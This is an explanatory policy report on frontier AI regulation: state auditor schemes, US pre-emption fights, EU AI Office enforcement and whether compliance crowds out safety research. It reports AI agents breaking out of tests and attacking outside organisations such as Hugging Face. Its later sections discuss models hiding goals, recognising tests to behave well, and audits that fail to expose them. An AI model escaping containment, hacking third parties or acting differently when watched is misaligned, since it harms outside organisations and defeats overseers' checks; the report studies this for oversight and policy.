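Private firms can pay specialists closer to what developers pay them, which few state agencies can do. They can also change their tests when models improve, without waiting for a legislature, and several firms can work at once when developers release models in the same month. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year just to administer an earlier version of the auditor scheme. The upper figure is roughly the whole budget of the US institute, and testing frontier models itself would cost a state far more.

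Outside auditors can also see records the public never will, and an annual audit gives staff a reason to keep those records honestly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord also rely on outsiders for some verification.

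### The case against

The client usually chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

Better evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the other auditors to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes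 together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. But the experiment suggests that private auditing can work if the client doesn't control the auditor.

California has adopted only part of this approach. It bans fees that depend on the result and lets people report misconduct, but developers still choose their auditors, and the agency does not have to repeat any of their tests. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia says his state is considering how to avoid the same conflict of interest.

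Audit methods are another problem. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said on the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standard. According to MLex (2026), the software industry group BSA made a similar objection to the California bills and warned of "fragmentation" if the state set up its own regime before national and international standards were ready. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

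Few organisations have tested frontier models in depth, and many of the people who know how to do it have worked for a developer. The 12-month rule protects independence but further reduces the number of eligible auditors. Accounting firms may take on some of the audits, because AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards. They are well prepared to check approvals and records, but most would need outside help to test whether a model can attack a company network.

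### Why the developers agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California bills. Their support was more surprising than that of Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to PYMNTS.

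In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admits that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and attributes its change of position to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He would still prefer Congress to require independent assessments. He also wants companies to be required to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during testing. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in this way a few weeks earlier.

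When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported an expert's doubts about the company's motives. Audits cost a large developer little and could burden a rival that has just crossed the revenue threshold. They may also help keep state officials out of OpenAI's laboratories. In July, Lehane (2026) had supported independent audits in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but argued that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts, who he thought could do them better. His view of what a state agency can do is reasonable, but this arrangement would leave private auditors as the states' main source of technical evidence, and OpenAI would choose its own auditors.

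### Federal attempts to override the states

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Technology companies want one national rulebook because definitions and deadlines may differ between states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people adopt AI.

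In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to act without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can sue, but a judge needs a federal statute or a constitutional rule to strike down a state law.

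Political pressure has achieved more. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia still went on to beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

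A US House draft from June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The main bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require transparency and outside audits from developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

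Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan proposed turning this limit into a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its annual one. Courts might still have to decide which law is "more protective" when a state demands faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law does. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

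The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could veto whatever it passes. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex she expected more states to follow California on audits in 2027.

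## EU enforcement since August 2026

The EU has its own officials in the AI Office check developers' safety work, whereas Illinois will have developers hire private auditors. Steptoe's *The EU AI Office Is Established* dates its creation to February 2024. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and has no separate legal existence. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* quotes a definition under which every mention of the AI Office in the AI Act means the Commission. The Commission, which also negotiates trade with the US, therefore decides whether to fine an American developer.

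### The AI Office and its advisers

The European Commission says its AI Office has six units. Judging by their names, only two deal with regulation or safety, while others promote robotics, innovation and AI in health care. British ministers separated these two kinds of work in 2023.

The AI Safety unit supervises the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36 in late July. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Some people may have left between the two counts, or they may cover different posts. Both figures are well short of the 100 that the chairs of the Code of Practice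 wanted. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the office offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, hired only EU citizens and took months to fill a post, and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of its staff had moved to the UK institute, which pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of almost any nationality.

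The search for a lead scientific adviser took longest. The Commission advertised the job in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that it was still recruiting. On 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began, the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. The office therefore spent the first year of the legal duties without the person meant to lead its scientific work on testing.

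A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, who all helped to write the Code and now advise on enforcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission can respond by using its powers, but the panel cannot give a company orders.

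### From a question to a fine

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. The table is based on Christoph and on *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider complies | Demand documents and further information |
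| Evaluation (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it |
| Measures (Article 93) | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk | Require the provider to comply or reduce the risk; in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After giving the provider a chance to respond | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

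The fixed amount of €15 million is the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of any larger turnover is more than €15 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The office prefers to begin by discussing its concerns with the provider in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Even when a case reaches the stage of ordering measures, the provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and take no further action.

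The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes far beyond the voluntary access that the British and American institutes get. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, officials can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They can ask for the same access as the company's own employees and make the company switch off any logging that would let it watch their tests.

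The same regulation lets the Commission temporarily block a model in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. But signatories of the Code can wait until release day to report on a model, so officials may not have that evidence in time.

The Commission can fine a provider only after opening formal proceedings. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Opening proceedings does not mean the provider has broken the law, and the Commission can close the case without a fine.

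### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but this must be wrong because MLex reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

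On safety and security, the office asked how providers protected their models, whether independent outsiders had evaluated them, and how they monitored the models' use after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

The other set, about training data and copyright, went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received this set. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of more than 30 companies "in two main areas", according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, so the number may include those asked about safety. He did not name any of them.

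The requests were binding, although they did not accuse anyone of a breach. There was some confusion about whether companies had to answer, because the office titled the documents "Simple request for information" and Regnier used similar words. For AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, the amended act lets a company ignore a simple request but not a formal decision. But these requests concerned the underlying models, and under the European Commission's *Article 91* a model's provider "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for simple requests. A company can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer and, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, for refusing to answer.

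### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials without discussing access, according to CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*. The Commission wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos, and Regnier warned that the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

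When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, the companies told the Commission before they told the public. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* quotes an official who said on 31 July that the Commission would consider a more formal response. Both companies then voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen announced in Dublin five days later that the office had "started enforcing these rules". She did not name the companies that had received requests, but the press identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic.

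The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. The two requests could have been a general one in August and another about the incidents in October, but the Commission has not confirmed this.

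On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month but perhaps not until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. At that point the Commission had not announced proceedings against either company or fined anyone.

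Some news reports had already described an investigation in October. That description was fair in the everyday sense, but an investigation does not mean that a formal case exists, because the Commission can ask questions and even test a model before it opens proceedings.

### Does the AI Act cover tests?

Both companies' agents caused trouble during testing, and some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to testing at all. Their argument runs as follows:

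1. The safety duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.
2. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Springlex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* reproduces this wording.
3. A company that tests a model it has not yet released is doing research or development.
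4. The company therefore has no safety duties for that model until release, whatever happens in the test.

Article 55 makes this argument harder to accept because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the duties never applied before release, it is unclear why legislators mentioned development. The lawyers could answer that some risks begin in development but only matter later, such as when a model acquires a tendency to deceive in training and then deceives customers. On that view, a provider must address the source of the risk but has no duty to make the tests themselves safe.

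The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the computing threshold is stronger evidence against them, because it can arise months before release. Legislators evidently wanted at least one duty to apply during development.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. This position is sensible but difficult to find in the act's text, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone.

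Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This fits Article 55 better, but the Commission would have to explain why the exemption does not protect that research.

The Commission may have an easier case against OpenAI than this general dispute suggests. According to Stan, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. OpenAI had released Sol's generation, GPT-5.6, on 9 July, shortly before the attack. The exemption covers only the period before a model goes on the market, so it offers little protection for a model already on sale. OpenAI would have to show that it was testing a separate model, or that Sol was not yet available in the EU. The exemption would be a much better defence for a model that only the developer's own staff had used.

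The attack on Hugging Face happened after the safety duties took effect in August 2025 but before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The companies might also object, therefore, to being fined for it. The Commission could avoid this objection by concentrating on what they did afterwards, which may be why it asked how they had changed their risk assessments. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, and only they can settle what the exemption means.

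### What each reading would mean inside a laboratory

If the lawyers are right, a developer could test its most capable model internally for a year, with internet access and weak monitoring, without owing the EU a risk assessment for those tests. It could also postpone its duties by delaying a release. The summer's incidents happened before release or in tests separate from a release, so European law would not cover one of the more dangerous parts of a developer's work.

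But the exemption also protects useful research, such as deliberately training a model to deceive or testing one without its safeguards. If every such experiment needed a report that would satisfy a regulator, safety teams would run fewer of them, and smaller developers might run none.

Under the official's reading, the act would not cover these experiments unless something escaped. The weakness of this reading is that a company's duties would depend partly on luck. Two developers might test hacking agents in equally insecure environments. If one agent found a way out and attacked a French hospital, while the other did not happen to look for one, only the first developer would come under the act, although both took the same risk. A careful company would have to follow the rules in every dangerous test, because it could not know beforehand whether they would apply.

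The Commission learned of these incidents early because both developers reported them. If those reports lead to the first fines under the act, other companies' lawyers may advise them to report only what the law requires.

Treating weak containment as a failure of risk assessment would address the problem more directly. Before a test, a developer would have to decide whether the agent could reach the internet, who would watch it and how staff could stop it. The developer could then remove a model's safeguards for research as long as the environment was secure. This would do the most for safety, but legislators would be better placed to create such a duty than officials interpreting one word in Article 55. A clear amendment would also be fairer to the companies, since the current text can support both sides.

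### What officials can verify

The AI Office has strong formal powers, but the Commission says the Office has so far used only requests for information against OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows roughly how much officials could check themselves and what they would still have to accept from the company.

| Question | What officials can check | What they must largely take on trust |
|---|---|---|
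| Has the provider published a training summary? | Whether the document exists and covers the required subjects | Whether it leaves anything out |
| Do the safeguards work? | Whether testers can get round them | How often customers get round them |
| What could the model do without safeguards? | Its results in their own tests | Whether the company's engineers could get more out of it |
| Does the company test its models securely? | Designs, policies and any surviving logs | What happened in tests that it did not record |

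The copyright requests are therefore the easiest to enforce, because an official with no technical training can see when a company has not published a summary. The questions about test environments are the hardest to enforce and the most relevant to the summer's incidents. Officials can examine a model today, but they have to reconstruct a test that took place in July from records that the company made and selected.

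Officials also have limited ways to look for missing records. According to Mondaq, the Commission can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system built by the same company as its underlying model. ChatGPT would probably qualify. Mondaq mentions no such power for investigations of models, and neither Article 91 nor the European Commission's *Article 92* provides one. Officials might therefore be able to inspect OpenAI's premises when investigating ChatGPT, but not when investigating an experiment in its research laboratory.

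Employees could fill part of the gap through the secure channel that the AI Office has opened for whistleblowers. Someone who worked on a test may know that a report omits an earlier escape. But employees would have to take a considerable personal risk to report it, and the final Code weakened the commitment against retaliation.

Outside experts can supplement the office's staff. They must be independent of the provider, and the Commission looks at contracts from at least the previous 12 months, which limits who is eligible much as California's rule does for auditors. Experts must also be able to protect a model's weights from theft, which may be difficult for a university department or small consultancy.

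With around 40 people, the safety unit can probably test a few models well or read most companies' reports, but it can hardly do both for every major release. The UK institute has more than twice as many technical staff. The EU could sensibly use its resources to repeat the tests behind a few claims from each report. Companies would not know in advance which claims officials would check, so they would have reason to be careful with all of them. Christoph warns that without useful safety information, the EU will have created paperwork that "benefits no one". Requests for information alone cannot rule that out, because a company that has misjudged its own model can give honest but wrong answers.

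### Pressure from Washington

Both companies facing possible proceedings are American. Donald Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg expects the cases to increase tension with his government.

The EU's strongest power is to withdraw a model from the market, but its dependence on American models limits how far it can use that power. Withdrawing a leading model would hurt European companies that had built products on it. The United States can also cut off the supply, as it briefly did with Anthropic's best models in June. Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about Europe's dependence at a hearing in July, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. But American developers want European customers, so breaking off the relationship would hurt both sides.

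There is no public evidence that American pressure has changed a decision in this case. Bloomberg gave no reason for a possible delay until January, and the Commission received the companies' replies only ten days before the story appeared.

The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that any penalty would take time. The main duties under the Digital Services Act took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year, even though the officials involved had more staff than the AI Office and long experience of competition cases. If the AI Office moves at a similar pace, proceedings opened this winter would be unlikely to produce a fine before 2028.

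## Whether compliance has displaced research

The EU and California already require large AI developers to document how they manage the dangers of their models, and two more American states will follow. The people best able to do this work are often people who could otherwise be doing safety research. The fear that compliance displaces research rests on four premises:

1. Authorities can enforce only what somebody can check.
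2. People can check only what they can already measure.
3. Nobody can yet measure the answers to the hardest questions in alignment, such as whether a model is hiding its goals.
4. Money and talent follow enforceable duties.

If all four are true, research on the hardest questions should suffer. But this conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the supply of money and talent is roughly fixed. If legal duties bring new people into the field, the hardest questions could receive a smaller share of the total and still have more people working on them.

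### What authorities can check

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, support the first three premises. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each, they compared the model access needed to check the required evidence with the access independent testers usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

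Outside testers could not check everything in any of the seven cases examined most closely. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, did best because it breaks broad principles down into specific tests. California's SB 53 did worst because checking a developer's claims about catastrophic risk would require access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely get.

Seth and Sankarapu think three pressures keep the gap open: companies want to release quickly, countries want to compete, and tests of outward behaviour are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. Once one law accepts the easier tests, later laws are likely to copy it. They offer this as a reasonable expectation and don't claim to have proved it. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text, and had to use their own judgment about how much access each one presumes. The gap may be smaller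 than they suggest, because these laws mostly require a company to assess a danger rather than prove its absence.

Trump's order of June 2026 fits the second premise well. It covers only hacking, which testers can measure better than most dangers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that even here no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

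However, the first two premises describe today's laws better than they describe what a law could do. Legislators can regulate conduct, for example by requiring developers to keep dangerous agents off the internet during tests. Regulators can enforce such a rule without a theory of machine goals. Legislators can also put the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so it has a reason to pay for research into dangers it cannot measure. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this, because a provider must judge the risks acceptable before it continues. But the provider writes its own definition of "acceptable", which removes much of the pressure to do that research.

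### A duty to show that a model has no hidden goals

Suppose a law required a developer to show that its model has no goals it hides from the people in charge of it. The developer could submit several kinds of evidence today.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of clean test results | The model rarely misbehaves in situations like the tests | Whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test |
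| Measurements of test awareness | How far to trust the clean results | Awareness that the model does not express |
| Readings of the model's internal activity | Whether it resembles known cases of deception | Deception of an unfamiliar kind |
| A search by investigators | That certain methods found nothing | Goals those methods miss |
| The model's own account | A lead to investigate, if the model confesses | Almost everything, if it does not |
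| A containment plan | Limits on the damage a hidden goal could do | Whether the model has one |

How much the clean test results are worth depends on how well the model recognises tests. Imagine that officials start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and that it then passes 3,000 tests. Assume that a model with such a goal would recognise nine tests in ten, and would misbehave in 1 per cent of those it did not recognise. Its chance of passing all 3,000 is:

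(1 − 0.1 × 0.01)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A harmless model would pass them all, so the officials can lower their suspicion a great deal:

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.006

Passing a set of tests can lower the suspicion that a model is harmful from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But a harmful model that recognises every test will pass them all just as a harmless one would, so the suspicion should stay at 10 per cent. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that behaviour in a finite set of tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that adapts to being tested.

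This problem has already affected real assessments. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that scored close to zero for misalignment but frequently identified the tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK institute's researchers try to measure the problem by recording how often models mention a test without prompting, and by separately asking them to tell tests from real use.

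Internal evidence avoids some of these difficulties. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for instance to recognise deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only 100 answers in a million are deceptive, such a probe will catch nearly all of them and also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so about 99 per cent of its alarms will be false. It would be a useful guide for investigators, but an official could not rely on it alone.

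Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give the best figures on investigators' searches for hidden behaviours, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent using the best tool, which had another model produce many varied prompts. Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tool. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples.

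The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one would probably do better. But all 56 models were hiding something, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a model that was hiding nothing. A goal that arose by accident in training might also be harder to find than one researchers planted.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes another method, which is to train a model to report its own hidden objectives. This needs no access to the model's internals, and any objective the model reported would give investigators something specific to check. But if the model reported nothing, it may have no hidden objectives, or the training may have failed.

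A company could file all of this and still not have shown that its model has no hidden goals. It could honestly report which methods its investigators used, how often those methods expose planted goals, and that the investigators found no hidden goals. A sensible law would require that report and a containment plan, but would not require the company to certify that the model has no hidden goals, because nobody can justify that claim.

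Seth and Sankarapu similarly want laws to separate claims that ordinary tests can support, such as limits on bias, from claims that a model has no hidden objectives. They also propose a voluntary trial in which an outside verifier repeats a developer's internal measurements and publishes the result even if the measurements fail. The secure hardware for this can handle models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet the largest ones.

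The third premise is therefore correct for now, though researchers have begun to measure parts of the problem. If the law required AuditBench or something like it, companies would have a reason to improve their scores whether or not their models became safer.

### Scores that rise without extra safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem in existing safety tests. Their term means presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They worked as follows:

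1. They collected the scores of dozens of models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined the scores into a single measure of general ability, using the pattern that best accounts for the differences between models. For the models trained to chat, this pattern explained about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the same models by this measure and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that they were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that they were opposite.

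The table gives some of their results for chat models. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
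| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the tests largely tracked general ability. A company can raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and then announce that it has made the model safer. In the last row, more capable models did worse.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons for safetywashing. People tend to label anything a safety team produces as safety research, scientists describe their work in terms that appeal to funders, and companies want to look responsible. They think companies try harder to look responsible when regulators are watching, which supports the fear that compliance has displaced research. But the other two reasons have nothing to do with regulation, so safetywashing would happen even if there were no legal duties.

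The correlations need careful interpretation. A hospital benefits when a model repeats fewer medical myths, even if the improvement came from more computing power. Ren and colleagues also count GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as a safety test because researchers use it in experiments on supervising advanced AI. But GPQA tests knowledge, so its correlation of 0.78 with ability is unsurprising.

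*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety tests measure a model's potential for harm, which depends on who uses it and how. GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because it could help design a weapon. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests of agents and found several reports of agents that recognised an action as unsafe and then carried it out, which a test of knowledge would miss.

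Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests of AI agents. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company could choose the one that flattered its model. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. About 52.7 per cent are unsafe, and under the official scoring rule a program that always answers "unsafe" gets:

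2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The correlation between R-Judge scores and general knowledge also depended on the scoring rule. It was strong when the score gave credit for spotting unsafe records and close to zero when it counted only safe ones. Correlations like those Ren and colleagues reported can therefore depend on the scoring rule as well as on the subject of the test.

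Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion. Two of the safety measures seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models the correlation was 0.02, so a regulator who had based a rule on the first result would have been responding to chance.

### Theories of auditing, compliance and capture

Social scientists have studied similar problems in other fields for decades. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the rapid spread of auditing in Britain, where hospitals, universities and councils had to show inspectors that they were well run. Auditors could seldom judge the quality of teaching or medicine directly, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling quality. Power described much of this auditing as a ritual that reassured the public and also led organisations to reshape their work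 so that auditors could inspect it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates what Power meant. The company will hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy, and the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Power's theory also fits a state audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework, but it fits direct testing, such as the UK institute's simulated attacks, much less well. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside experts to criticise the company's reasoning in public, but requires this only for very capable models and heavily redacted reports.

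The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but did not explain in detail what employers had to do. Companies responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and complaints procedures. Judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called such measures symbolic when they looked like compliance but changed little. More broadly, she argued that companies had helped to decide what the law meant, an idea known as legal endogeneity.

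*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) applies Edelman's theory to AI policy. The theory closely fits the history of safety frameworks, which developers wrote first and lawmakers in the EU and California then made compulsory. It fits less well where the EU's Code added conditions that companies had avoided, such as outside evaluation and a margin for error. The theory's final stage, in which regulators accept a framework as proof of safety, has not happened either, and the AI Office has not yet fined anyone. If the office's first decisions depend only on whether a framework exists, Edelman's theory will have held for AI too.

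Regulatory capture is the most familiar of the three ideas. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as any process through which special interests influence what the state does. The article considers AI especially vulnerable because the technology changes fast, a few companies control most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture need not involve corruption, and uses capture as an argument against a central AI regulator.

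Dependence on company expertise is easy to find. Britain recruited its institute's senior staff from developers, and OpenAI pays for part of the institute's alignment fund. But Dal Bó's definition of capture is so broad that it also covers the charities that placed fellows in Congress, which often wanted stricter rules than the companies did. Critics can also blame capture for a weak law or for a strict one that keeps out small rivals, so the theory is hard to refute. It also does not explain why the White House took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks. Capture theory is most useful for asking who wanted a specific clause and who benefits from it.

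### Where people and money have gone

Power, Edelman and the capture theorists explain how compliance can become hollow, but not whether it takes people away from research. The most useful figures come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with estimates of how many people work full-time in the field.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | about 300 | about 600 |
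| Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 |
| Technical share of the total | 75% | 55% |

The table can't settle whether compliance has displaced research, because nobody knows how many researchers there would have been if governments had stayed out. Those who believe it has can cite the last row, while those who doubt it can cite the doubling of technical researchers in the first. Academic interest in policy also grew, with the number of researchers listing "AI governance" as a subject on Google Scholar rising from 45 in 2022 to more than 300.

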